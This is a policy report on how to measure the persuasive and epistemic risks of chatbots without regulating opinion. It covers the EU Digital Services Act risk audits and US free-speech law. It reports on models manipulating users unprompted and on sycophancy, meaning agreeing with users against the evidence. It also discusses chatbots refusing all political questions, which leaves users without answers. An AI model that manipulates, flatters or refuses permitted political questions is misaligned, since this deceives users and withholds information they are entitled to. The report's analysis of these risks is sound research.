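# Assessing persuasion and epistemic risks of language models without regulating speech

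## The problem: measuring influence without judging opinions

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, generate text in reply to what a user types. People ask them about politics, among many other things, and experiments show that a conversation with one can change a person's mind. Researchers and regulators have therefore begun to study how strongly these systems influence people, by what means, and how this affects the public's ability to reason. But a government that examines how citizens form their opinions is already close to examining the opinions themselves.

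A chatbot's influence on people's opinions can be measured separately from whether those opinions are right. In a hypothetical example, a town is about to vote on a tax on second homes. Ana asks a chatbot why she should support the tax and reads that it would pay for cheap housing and bring empty houses back onto the market. Ben asks the same chatbot why he should oppose it and reads that it would drive away visitors and reduce work for local builders. Both end up more convinced than before.

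A regulator could measure how much each of the two conversations changed its reader's views, compared with similar people who had no such conversation. It could then check whether the chatbot made up a revenue figure, told Ben that voting ends tonight when it ends next week, or hid that a builders' association had paid for the reply. It can do all of this without taking a position on the tax. A regulator that instead chose which of the two answers to permit would be deciding which arguments voters may hear, even if its economists were right about second homes.

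A *reversal test* distinguishes these regulators. An assessor switches the political side of a message, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the verdict changes. An objection to a false closing date still holds after the switch, because the date is equally false for Ana and Ben, but a verdict that the anti-tax answer is unacceptable does not.

Suppose, though, that the conversation in favour of the tax moves people six points and the one against it moves them two. The first regulator can report that gap but cannot conclude from it alone that the chatbot is slanted, because the case for the tax may be better.

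### What the words mean

In this report, *persuasion* means changing what someone believes or does by giving reasons or appeals that the person can inspect and reject. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion from other influence in the same way. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mostly at Google DeepMind, uses the word more broadly and divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation.

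*Manipulation* means changing what someone believes or does by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning. Many philosophers add that the manipulator must intend it. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative output by how a text is likely to influence its reader, without requiring intent. This is practical because an assessor working from a transcript can't observe a model's motives, if it has any.

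*Deception* is manipulation that works by giving someone a false belief. A lot of manipulation involves no deception. For example, a chatbot could play on a user's fear of losing his job while saying only true things. A chatbot can also say something false without deceiving in this sense, if the falsehood is a mistake that serves no further purpose.

These distinctions are easier to define than to apply to a transcript. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice", and give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound health research and shames the client's body in the same session. The distinction is even harder to sustain in political argument. A warning that young families will have to leave town gives the reader a reason to vote for the tax and also appeals to the reader's fear. Two careful graders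 can disagree about how to classify it, and in such cases their own politics can affect the grade.

Influence can be harmful in its means or in its results. *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI*, Şimşek's background paper for the Forum on Information and Democracy, calls these process harm and outcome harm. They can occur separately. If a chatbot frightens Ana into a position that happens to be correct, the process was bad even though the outcome was fine. Honest argument can also end badly if nobody in the conversation knew to mention a fact the person lacked. Process harm is a much safer target for assessors who want to avoid judging opinions, because an assessor who counts "opposes the tax" as a bad outcome has taken a side.

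*Epistemic harm* is damage to people's ability, individually or collectively, to form well-founded beliefs. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper et al., 2026) similarly describes risks to humanity's "collective capacity to form accurate beliefs". Because the harm is to people's capacity to form beliefs, a voter does not suffer it merely by coming to oppose the tax. But a voter who can no longer tell the council's real budget from an invented one has suffered epistemic harm, whichever way the vote goes.

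The harm can also spread from the group to the individual. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how people who collectively come to accept weaker grounds for belief then lower their individual standards too.

### Four routes to harm

People can use a model to persuade at scale. A campaign, a lobby or a foreign government can have a chatbot talk to thousands of voters, or have a model write messages that people then send. In both cases the persuader is a person using the model as a tool. Cost is part of the attraction. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuasion by language model costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, once the price of reaching people is included, against $100 for traditional campaigning. This saving is useful but modest, and campaigning is a lawful activity that democracies want. Cheap argument becomes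 harmful when it comes with something else, such as false identities or fabricated evidence.

A provider, the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, can steer its own users. It picks the training data and writes the standing instructions, so it could tilt every answer about the tax. It could do this by *overt persuasion*, arguing openly on a set topic, or by *covert persuasion*, slipping the view into conversations about other things, as when Ben asks about roof repairs and gets an aside on the burdens of second-home owners. *Generative AI and Democracy* (Helberger, de Vreese and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Council of Europe, stresses that a handful of very large companies lead the development of these systems, so one company's decision can reach a great many conversations at once. However, slanted output does not prove steering, because, as Şimşek points out, models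 can absorb a political skew from unrepresentative training text without anyone choosing it.

A model can also manipulate users without being asked to. The problem here is how it influences them rather than which opinions it favors. Şimşek gives two explanations: models pick up manipulative patterns from the human writing they learn from, and training that rewards approval, engagement or clicks lets models score well by influencing users. A familiar result is *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to agree with the user against the evidence.

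Ana and Ben each asked for one side of the argument and got it. If they had only mentioned their leanings and asked what the tax would do, the same replies would have been sycophantic. An assessor who sees the answers without the questions cannot tell which case it is. Assessors also need to distinguish efficacy from propensity, because a model could flatter users constantly without changing what they believe or do. *Efficacy* is how far a model changes beliefs or behaviour, and *propensity* is how often it tries to change them or uses manipulative means.

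Lastly, public reasoning can decay with no persuader at all. Four things can cause this:

- Errors. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR, just before the November 2026 midterm elections, that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong.
- Uniform answers. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems report the news and other AI systems take in and spread those reports. Yang and colleagues hold that such loops already make ideas more alike.
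- Reliance. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that citizens who hand the forming of their opinions to a model may end up with less coherent preferences and less capacity to reason alone. The claim is about slow change over years, which makes it the hardest of the four to test.
- Lost trust. Once convincing fakes are common, a politician whom a genuine recording embarrasses can dismiss it as AI-generated, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Only 20% of American adults in AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate.

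A test of how persuasive a model is would miss all four.

### Rules about speech, and three different duties

American constitutional law sorts rules about speech by what sets them off.

- A *content-based rule* applies, or applies differently, because of what someone says. Example: "Chatbots may not discuss local taxes in the week before a vote."
- A *content-neutral rule* applies whatever anyone says. Example: "No account may send more than a hundred automated messages an hour."
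- *Viewpoint discrimination* means treating one side of a question worse than the other because of its opinion. Example: "Chatbots may argue for the tax but not against it."

Real proposals are often hard to classify. A ban on giving voters a false closing date is content-based, since an official has to read the message to apply it, but it treats supporters and opponents of the tax alike. A ban on "manipulative messages about taxes" names no side, but it discriminates by viewpoint in practice if enforcers notice appeals to fear only when opponents make them.

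A law's effect on speech also depends on whether it requires a provider to assess a risk, publish the findings, or act on them.

Assessment is the form of oversight that interferes least with speech. A *risk assessment* is a company's own study of the risks it creates, and an *audit* is an outsider's check of that study and of what the company did in response. Neither removes anything from a conversation. They can still do some harm, because companies can see from an official list of risks which subjects officials are watching, and cautious companies may start to avoid them.

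Requiring a company to publish its findings compels it to speak, which raises a separate free-speech question. Publication lets voters, rivals and researchers check the findings, but it also gives politicians a reason to put pressure on the company. If it reports that its model moves people towards supporting a tax, it can expect complaints from politicians who oppose that tax.

A duty to reduce a risk goes further than the other two duties, because it can change what users are able to read. The effect depends on how the provider reduces the risk. Correcting the false closing date does not affect either argument about the tax. But the easiest way for a provider to reduce political influence is to have its model refuse political questions, and then neither Ana nor Ben gets an answer. A neutrally worded duty then has a content-based result. The EU's law on large online platforms contains all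 three duties, and people who argue about the law often have different duties in mind.

### Two worries

Proponents of assessment worry that unmeasured influence could distort democratic choice. Helberger and colleagues start from the premise that democracy depends on people being able to share information and contest one another's views. Opponents can see a television advertisement and reply to it, but a chatbot conversation is private, so nobody else knows what it contained.

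In the largest public study that Simon describes, more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 models, and their attitudes moved by around 10 points on a 100-point scale relative to a control group. If a widely used model shifted attitudes in one direction by a similar amount, its errors would not cancel out across users, as the errors of a million separate acquaintances might, and no one would know about the shift without measuring it.

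How many people are exposed is a separate question, and estimates depend on how surveys word it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults from September 2026, in which 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports an October survey by the Pew Research Center, in which only 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the elections. The AP-NORC poll counted plans as well as use, and asked about AI in general rather than chatbots.

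*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 40% of those users, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate. If a slanted model changed the vote of one in ten of them, about 0.3% of adults would vote differently, enough to swing only a very close race.

Undecided voters, whom campaigns most want to reach, also seem less likely to ask chatbots about candidates. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports that 9% of undecided voters were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 15% of those backing Democrats and 17% of those backing Republicans. But many people now see AI answers without looking for them. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of American adults come across these summaries at least sometimes.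 The present danger to elections therefore looks modest, but it could grow considerably.

The opposite worry is that officials could use "epistemic risk" to justify suppressing lawful opinion, even in good faith. Suppose a ministry that believes in the tax on second homes sees what it considers false claims about the tax spreading. It classes them as a threat to public reasoning and asks providers to deal with them. Some of the claims are false, some are exaggerations, and some are forecasts that the ministry's economists dislike. The providers have no stake in the tax and some fear of fines, so they remove all the claims.

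*Who Checks the Fact Checkers* gives a reason to expect such mistakes even from honest officials. To know that an item is misinformation, they must trust the process that identified it, but to trust that process, they must already know that the items it identifies are misinformation. A central authority can repeat this circular reasoning and grow more confident without correcting its mistakes.

The circularity argument applies only where nobody has independent access to the truth or to the reliability of the process. It doesn't apply to a closing date, which anyone can check against the official notice, but it does apply to whether the tax will hurt builders, which nobody can check in that way. It also doesn't apply to measuring influence, since counting how many points Ana moved requires no opinion on whether she was right to move. It is the biggest problem for definitions of epistemic harm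 that include "accurate beliefs", because somebody then has to say which beliefs are accurate.

An assessor who takes both worries seriously has reason to start with online platforms, where companies have already carried out risk assessments under a legal duty and critics have already called the results censorship. The legal limits come next, because they constrain which definitions of harm a state can use. The assessor then has to define the harm and set the level that calls for action before seeing any results, or else everyone will want the line drawn where it suits their side. The last step is to test how persuasive the model is and how often it manipulates or misstates facts.

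Paid participants in an experiment give a chatbot more attention than most people do at home, so the assessor must then estimate the effect in ordinary use and audit the chatbots people actually talk to for slant, error and refused opinions. The choice of measures comes last, and each one should go through the reversal test before anyone adopts it.

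## What platform risk audits did, and why they were called censorship

The European Union's 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, to study the harm they may do to society, including to public debate. Most of these services are platforms where users or traders post things, such as YouTube, TikTok and the shopping site Temu, and the rest are search engines. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services qualify. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) puts the total at 28, including ChatGPT since August.

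### One risk, followed through the law

Article 34 requires each company to identify and assess its *systemic risks*, meaning risks to society that come from the design, functioning or use of its service. The company must do this at least once a year, and again before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The law lists four groups of risk:

- illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression;
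- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security;
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

The law does not define "civic discourse", so each company has to decide what to look for. Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025), its third annual report, covers Google Search and four other services from July 2024 to June 2025. Google says it built its own method because regulators had offered no guidance. It divided the four groups of risks into 42 "risk statements", each describing one possible harm.

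For each statement, Google estimated the *inherent risk*, which combines how severe and how probable the harm would be if Google did nothing to prevent it. Google acknowledges that this is hypothetical, because its services launch with protections already in place. It then reviewed those protections and estimated the *residual risk* that remains.

For Search, Google considered civic discourse together with free expression and media pluralism. It looked at content removal, users' ability to make informed decisions about what to view, and the diversity of perspectives in the results. It found "low residual risk overall", as it had in 2023 and 2024.

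Google cites outside research to support this finding. In 2019 *The Economist* found no ideological bias in Google News results. Stanford researchers spent six months collecting the first page of results for every candidate for federal office in the 2018 American election, about four million links, and found that Search excluded neither left-wing nor right-wing sources. In 2022 a Hamburg team ran 3,537 German and American queries through four search engines, and Google's top results came from the widest range of sites. In a 2021 comparison of five search engines, Google was the only one that did not consistently return pages promoting conspiracy theories.

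These studies are decent evidence that Google ranked links fairly evenly some years ago, but poor evidence about European civic discourse in 2025. The newest is from 2022, before Google began placing AI-written summaries above its links, and the studies of political bias mostly concern American politics. None of the studies measured whether searching changed anyone's beliefs. The Stanford result is also weaker than it sounds, because a search engine can include both sides and still put one at the top.

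Article 35 requires companies to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they find, and to consider how those measures affect fundamental rights. Google's software detects searches about elections and gives more weight to source quality when answering them. During national elections it adds information panels from outside organisations. Google tells the people who rate its results to set aside their political views, and it states that Search ignores the political viewpoint of a page. It prefers to lower a page in the ranking rather than remove it, arguing that this does less damage to free expression.

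Under Article 37, an outside auditor then checks the company's compliance. In its *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), Google responds to its auditor's recommendations on two paragraphs of Article 34, so the auditor evidently wanted changes to how Google assesses risk.

Article 42 requires companies to publish their reports, minus confidential passages. Google published its 2025 report that December, before the legal deadline. Germans who voted in February 2025 still had to wait ten months to read how Google had rated the risk to civic discourse in the period that included their election.

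Finally, Article 40 lets outsiders examine the evidence. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that researchers who pass a vetting procedure can request a company's data to study systemic risks, and that other researchers have a right to data already public on the service. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Apart from a Commission investigation, this is the only step at which someone the company does not pay can test its rating of a risk as "low".

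### What the assessments and audits produced

Nineteen services published assessments and audits in late 2024, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025), which calls them an important step towards transparency. Outsiders could read for the first time how these companies thought about their own effects on society, but could not easily compare one company with another. Albert's *DSA risk assessment reports* (2024) describes early confusion over redactions, formats and publication dates.

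A second round followed a year later. Two advocacy groups, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Partnership for Democracy, read what Meta, Google, TikTok and X had written about civic discourse in both rounds, and what LinkedIn had written in the second. Their report, *From first to second iteration* (2026), grades each company from "very weak" to "very strong" on four points: whether it examines its own design as a source of risk, how broadly it understands civic discourse, whether outsiders can judge if its measures work, and how open it is about its staff and consultations. No company scored above the middle of the five grades on any point, and all of them scored "weak" or "very weak" on whether outsiders can judge their measures.

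The grades reflect what these groups want from platforms, and a reader with other priorities might grade differently. But one finding doesn't depend on anyone's politics. The companies list many measures without giving any baseline figures, measured outcomes or comparison with what would have happened without them. A reader can learn that a platform labels misleading posts, but not whether the labels have any effect. The groups also found that companies mostly blame hostile outsiders, such as foreign influence campaigns, and treat their own recommendation systems as neutral tools that others misuse.

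Companies also tend to rate their own risks favorably. Microsoft rates the remaining risk to civic discourse and elections from its search engine Bing, which includes generative AI features, as "Low". Google's result was the same, and both ratings may be right. But a company has an obvious reason to find a low remaining risk, because reporting a high one would invite the Commission to ask why it has not done more.

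Auditors are meant to correct for this. KPMG (2025), which itself audits companies under the law, compared the first round of audit reports and found that every one contained remarks of some kind. Auditors can test many of the law's duties directly, for example by submitting a complaint and seeing what happens to it. A finding of low risk to civic discourse is much harder to audit. The auditor can confirm that staff held the meetings and filled in the scores, but has no agreed standard for judging a score wrong.

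An auditor that criticizes a platform may lose the client. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave the company negative opinions on its risk assessment and its mitigation measures while the Commission was investigating both. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (2025) describes this as a break with the norm that the big accounting firms were trying to establish. X then changed auditors, the only company to do so. It may have had other reasons, but other auditors will have noticed that the change followed a critical report.

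The missing standard could have come from the European Board for Digital Services, where the EU's national regulators meet. The Board must publish a yearly overview of the main systemic risks and best practices for reducing them. Its first report appeared in November 2025. The second, by the Board and the Commission (European Board for Digital Services, 2026), draws on the published assessments of 25 services, audit reports and submissions from outside groups. Both reports list the measures that companies use without calling any of them good. The second also states that nothing in it is guidance on how to comply or a judgement on whether anyone has complied.

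Liberties and EPD criticised this restraint in the first report because companies may conclude that small improvements to their paperwork are enough. But the restraint has some merit for free expression, because regulators who published a model of healthy civic discourse would be telling companies what political debate should look like.

Readers can turn even a purely descriptive report into a demand for action. Five days after the Board adopted its second report, the EFCSN, a European network of fact-checking organisations, published *Elections, health, scams* (2026), which points out that platforms recognise disinformation as a big systemic risk and concludes that "Now they should act accordingly." Fact-checkers can reasonably want this, but a company that expects its admissions to be treated as obligations will be careful about what it admits.

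The Commission showed more clearly what it considers a bad assessment in May 2026, when it fined Temu €200 million for underestimating how often shoppers would come across illegal products. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online retail instead of evidence about its own site. An independent testing organisation made mystery purchases there, and a very high percentage of the phone chargers failed basic safety tests.

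The Commission could prove Temu wrong because product-safety rules already specify what a safe charger is. Mystery shoppers can't test the condition of civic discourse, which may be one reason the Commission has mostly turned to other subjects. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a summary for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes enforcement focused on children's safety and features such as infinite scroll and autoplay.

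It is doubtful that the Digital Services Act has protected elections. DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity* reviews the 2024 Romanian presidential election and the 2025 German and Polish elections, and finds "a sobering picture". Both critics and supporters of the law have grounds for complaint, because it has raised fears of censorship without clearly making elections safer.

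### Objections on grounds of free expression

The risks have no definition. "Civic discourse", for example, is not an established legal term, and people can disagree completely about what counts as good public debate even when they agree on what makes a charger unsafe. A company therefore cannot know in advance what would satisfy the regulator, yet it can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

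Defenders can point out that a closed list of risks would already be out of date. Legislators did not have ChatGPT in mind when they wrote the law, and Vermeulen and Lemoine take ChatGPT's designation as proof that the law can cover services that did not exist then. This is a good reason to keep the wording open when companies are looking for new risks, but a much weaker reason to fine a company for misjudging a risk that nobody has defined.

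**Lawful speech comes under the same duty.** Under recital 84 of the law's explanatory preamble, companies should also consider legal information that contributes to systemic risks, and should pay particular attention to misleading content. For example, a post claiming that the tax on second homes will put half the town's builders out of work is lawful and probably exaggerated. A platform that follows the recital has to consider whether it is spreading such claims.

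The reply is that the duty concerns the platform's systems rather than individual posts. Vermeulen and Lemoine stress the part of recital 84 that deals with how algorithms select and amplify content. A platform could respond with a content-neutral rule, such as a limit on how often users can forward any message, without anyone judging the claim about builders. But it could also rank "misleading" posts about the tax lower in the feed, which requires someone to decide which posts are misleading. The law permits both responses, so the objection holds only against some ways of complying.

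**Companies will remove too much.** Platforms that fear fines have a reason to delete doubtful posts, as the providers did in the example of the ministry and the tax. The law tries to counter this incentive by treating harm to free expression as a systemic risk, requiring platforms to give reasons when they restrict a post, and letting users complain to the platform or go to an outside dispute body.

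These safeguards depend on how well companies carry them out. In the second round of audits, KPMG found that duties on content moderation drew the most negative opinions, and that the handling of users' complaints was among the worst areas. Liberties and EPD add that companies' first assessments largely ignored over-removal and shadow banning, which means hiding a user's posts without telling them. So nobody has good figures on how much lawful speech the law has led companies to remove or hide, and neither its critics nor its defenders have shown whether the amount is large or small.

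**Officials can pressure companies without taking legal action.** In August 2024 Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner in charge of the law, published a letter to Elon Musk, the owner of X, shortly before Musk interviewed Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, live on the platform. Breton reminded Musk of X's duties under the law and linked them to the risk that the broadcast would amplify harmful content. He was warning a company about a political interview before it had taken place.

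The Commission replied that Breton had not agreed the letter's timing or wording with its president or his fellow commissioners. Breton left office the following month, and the letter led to no penalty for the interview. This is somewhat reassuring about the institution, but the problem remains because a company cannot challenge a letter in court as it can a formal decision.

**The European Commission, which enforces the rules, is a political body.** National governments nominate the commissioners, who also propose the EU's laws and negotiate with other countries. Henna Virkkunen, who speaks for the Commission on enforcement, is responsible for "tech sovereignty, security and democracy", a portfolio that combines industrial policy with the supervision of mostly foreign companies. An independent agency would be less open to suspicion.

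Defenders point out that courts can annul the Commission's decisions and that the Commission uses outside evidence. In the Temu case, it relied on an independent laboratory test, customs data and market inspectors' findings. But judicial review is slow. The Commission took 19 months to reach a decision after opening proceedings against Temu in October 2024, and a court could then take years to review that decision. A company that wants the matter to end sooner has a reason to do what the Commission seems to want.

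### Does "risk" hide political choices?

Some scholars of regulation worry less about a censor in Brussels than about the law's use of the word "risk". In the classic sense, a risk is a harmful event, such as a flood, to which an analyst can assign a probability and a severity. The state of civic discourse is not an event, and people disagree about what would count as damage to it. A company that gives it a risk score is relying on a view about how democracy should work, but the score looks like a technical finding.

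According to the same argument, this vocabulary also moves political disagreements to places where few people can take part. Google's own staff wrote its 42 risk statements. Consultants and auditors help determine what companies treat as normal practice, and regulators comment afterwards. The procedure leaves little room for citizens who think the real problem is the advertising business model or the size of the companies, because it takes the business as given and covers only its side effects. A government that wanted to repress its opponents could also use the vocabulary to describe them as a risk to public security.

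Defenders of the law answer that it does not let officials decide which opinions are false. Companies choose their own measures to reduce risks, and must take free expression into account when they do. Articles 34 and 35 do not let the Commission order the removal of a particular lawful post.

This answer correctly addresses the fear of direct state censorship, but it does not address the scholars' argument, and it supports that argument in one respect. If no public body decides what good civic discourse is, then the companies decide, in documents that few voters will read. The disagreement is about whether it is worse for officials to set a political standard openly or for companies to set one quietly. An assessor can avoid part of this choice by measuring things that don't require a theory of good debate, such as whether a service gives people the right closing date for a vote.

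### Washington's campaign against the law

The American government has adopted the censorship objection as policy. In July 2025 the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee published a staff report arguing that the law censors Americans as well as Europeans. Platforms tend to apply one set of content rules worldwide, so a rule they adopt to satisfy European regulators also limits what Americans can post. A second report, in February 2026, used documents the committee had obtained from companies to describe years of pressure from European officials in private meetings.

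The mechanism is plausible and extends the worry about over-removal, but it is less clear that the law leaves companies no choice. According to Digital Watch's *US platforms signal political shift in DSA risk reports*, LinkedIn's second report deleted references to its earlier commitments on health misinformation and civic integrity, while TikTok, which faces pressure from both the EU and the US, expanded its disclosures on election integrity and fact-checking. If the law had required LinkedIn's commitments, the company probably could not have dropped them from a document addressed to the regulator. The changes also suggest that companies adjust their risk reports to politics in both Washington and Brussels.

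In December 2025 the State Department imposed visa restrictions on Breton and on several leaders of European and American groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation, including the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called them "agents of the global censorship-industrial complex" and accused Europeans of coercing American platforms "to punish American viewpoints they oppose". He was accusing them of viewpoint discrimination, the most serious kind of speech restriction in American law.

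In *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters*, Kaye (2026), a law professor and former UN expert on freedom of expression, argues that there is no censorship or viewpoint discrimination, and that European governments were responding to years of online incitement against migrants and other minorities. Breton's letter is hard to reconcile with so complete a denial. But the visa restrictions also raise a problem for those who allege censorship, because the restrictions penalise private campaigners for what they advocated.

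Rubio's accusation can be tested against the one large penalty that an American platform had received by then. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a company had broken the Digital Services Act. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists three breaches. X sold blue checkmarks in a way that deceived users about who was behind an account and exposed them to impersonation and scams. Its archive of advertisements was too opaque and unreliable for researchers to use. It also obstructed researchers' access to data, which, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, undermined research into several systemic risks.

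None of these breaches depends on an opinion. A false account with a purchased checkmark misleads people equally whether it impersonates a supporter or an opponent of the tax, and a working archive would show both campaigns' advertisements. The decision therefore passes the reversal test, and the fine was not a punishment for speech. This does not show that the whole law passes, because the Commission was separately investigating how X handled systemic risks, where a judgement about opinions would be most likely to appear.

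ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's attempt to have the EU's General Court annul the fine. In its public statement the department mainly made a different complaint, that the Commission was reaching beyond its jurisdiction to control American companies. The Commission replied that it had plenty of evidence and that the court would decide.

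### ChatGPT comes under the law

Generative AI came under this system through search engines. In 2024 the Commission demanded internal documents from Microsoft about the AI features in Bing. According to EUbusiness, the Commission suspected a breach of the law over risks such as invented facts, deepfakes and automated manipulation that could mislead voters.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, until January 2027 to comply. OpenAI will then have to assess and reduce systemic risks, pay for an independent audit, give researchers access to data and publish its results. Because it has announced advertising in ChatGPT across Europe, it will also need a public archive of those advertisements. This is the first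 time a law has given people who study chatbots a claim on data from the most widely known one.

It is uncertain how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine put the number of EU users of its search function at 159.1 million, more than three times the threshold, but many conversations involve no web search. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) quotes the Commission as calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because searching the web is one of the ways it can answer users' prompts.

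The law plainly applies if Ana asks about the tax and ChatGPT looks up the council's budget, but it is less clear whether it applies when ChatGPT relies on its training. Article 34 extends to a service's "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as one of them. The Commission has not settled the question, which matters a lot for persuasion because a long exchange of arguments can take place without a search. The EU's separate AI Act instead places duties on the companies that develop the most capable models.

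The platform rules also fit a chatbot imperfectly. Google can defend ranking a page lower instead of removing it, because anyone who scrolls can still find it. A chatbot usually gives one answer, so if it leaves out the builders' argument against the tax, Ben has no second page of results to check. Choosing what a chatbot emphasises can therefore have almost the same effect as removing content.

### Design lessons for assessing models

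People who design assessments of language models should replace "negative effects on civic discourse" with quantities that people of opposite politics would measure the same way, such as the share of answers that give a wrong voting date, or how many points a conversation moves people for and against the same proposal. The company should publish each figure with a baseline, so readers can see the next year whether a measure worked. It should never publish a label such as "low" without the number behind it.

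An outside assessor should take some of the measurements on the live service, using questions the company has not seen. The mystery shoppers in the Temu case checked chargers this way, and the method would work equally well for factual questions about how to vote. It would not work for the question of whether the tax is a good idea, and the assessor should say so instead of inventing a score.

A regulator could assign auditors from an approved pool for a fixed term of several years, so that they would not lose a contract for giving a negative opinion, which may have happened to FTI. Auditors also need permission to repeat the company's tests, because they cannot detect a wrong measurement by checking meeting minutes.

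The assessment should report lost speech alongside harm. A person whose post is deleted by a platform usually finds out and can complain. When a chatbot refuses to discuss a tax, there is no author to object, and a user who never asked for an omitted argument won't notice that it is missing. Assessors therefore have to look for refusals and omissions themselves, using matched questions from both sides. If a company reduced its chatbot's false statements by refusing every political question, the results would then show both the improvement and a large loss of speech.

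Contacts between officials and companies also need rules. These could require an official who wants to raise a concern about political content to do so in writing, cite the measurement that prompted it, and publish the letter within a few days. The body that takes the measurements should have no power to order changes to a model, and the body with that power should have to give reasons that a court can review. Breton could still have written to Musk under these rules, but he would have had to cite a measurement, and none existed before the interview.

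## When a duty to assess becomes a rule about speech

A duty to assess a chatbot's risks can be lawful in the European Union but unconstitutional in the United States. The EU can order a company to report on the risks it poses to civic discourse. An American state that imposed the same requirement would probably lose in court, even if it didn't require anyone to remove content, because American law treats a compulsory report as speech in its own right. European courts instead ask whether the state has a good enough reason to interfere with speech.

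### The American tests

The First Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits the government from abridging the freedom of speech. Judges first ask whether a law affects protected expression. If it does, they ask whether the law is content-based, and the answer often decides the case.

Courts apply *strict scrutiny* to a content-based law, which means the government must prove that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would serve it. Few laws survive this test, and a ban on chatbots discussing local taxes before a vote would almost certainly fail. Courts apply *intermediate scrutiny* to a content-neutral law, which must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech without burdening much more speech than necessary. A limit of a hundred automated messages an hour would have a fair chance of passing.

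The freedom of speech includes a freedom not to speak. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering the state motto on his number plate. A law that specifies what a company must report changes the content of its speech, so courts ordinarily treat the law as content-based. A reporting duty can therefore treat supporters and opponents of the tax on second homes identically, pass the reversal test, and still face strict scrutiny.

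Commercial speech, which roughly means speech that proposes a transaction, is an exception. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to laws about it, and they apply an even more lenient test to some compulsory disclosures. That test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs, and the Supreme Court let Ohio require the missing information. Under *Zauderer*, a state may compel "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures if they reasonably relate to a legitimate interest, such as preventing deception, and are not unduly burdensome.

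For most assessment duties, the outcome of a case depends on whether a judge sees the report as facts about a product or as the company's opinion on a public controversy. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, faced this question twice in the summer of 2024. The same three judges heard both cases on the same day.

### A duty to find "harmful" content

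California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 covered online services that children were likely to use. Before launching a feature, a company had to write an assessment covering eight factors, including whether the design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content". It then had to make a timed plan to reduce or remove the risks it found. The maximum penalty for an intentional violation was $7,500 per child. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued.

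California argued that the duty concerned how companies manage data. Its lawyers suggested that a company could study the risk without taking a view on which material is harmful. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit tested this argument with the state's own example, in which a student researches eating disorders for a school project and the service then shows the student more material on eating disorders. The company cannot say whether this is a risk until it decides which of that material harms children.

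The judges found that the law compelled companies to give opinions on controversial subjects, and that the duty to reduce the risks "deputizes" them as the state's censors. Keeping the assessments confidential did not change this, because the First Amendment can apply even when only the government reads the compelled speech.

The duty probably failed strict scrutiny, because the state could have encouraged voluntary filters, taught parents and children to use them, or enforced existing criminal law. The judges also quoted the American Civil Liberties Union's warning that potentially harmful content would include news about war, school shootings and climate change.

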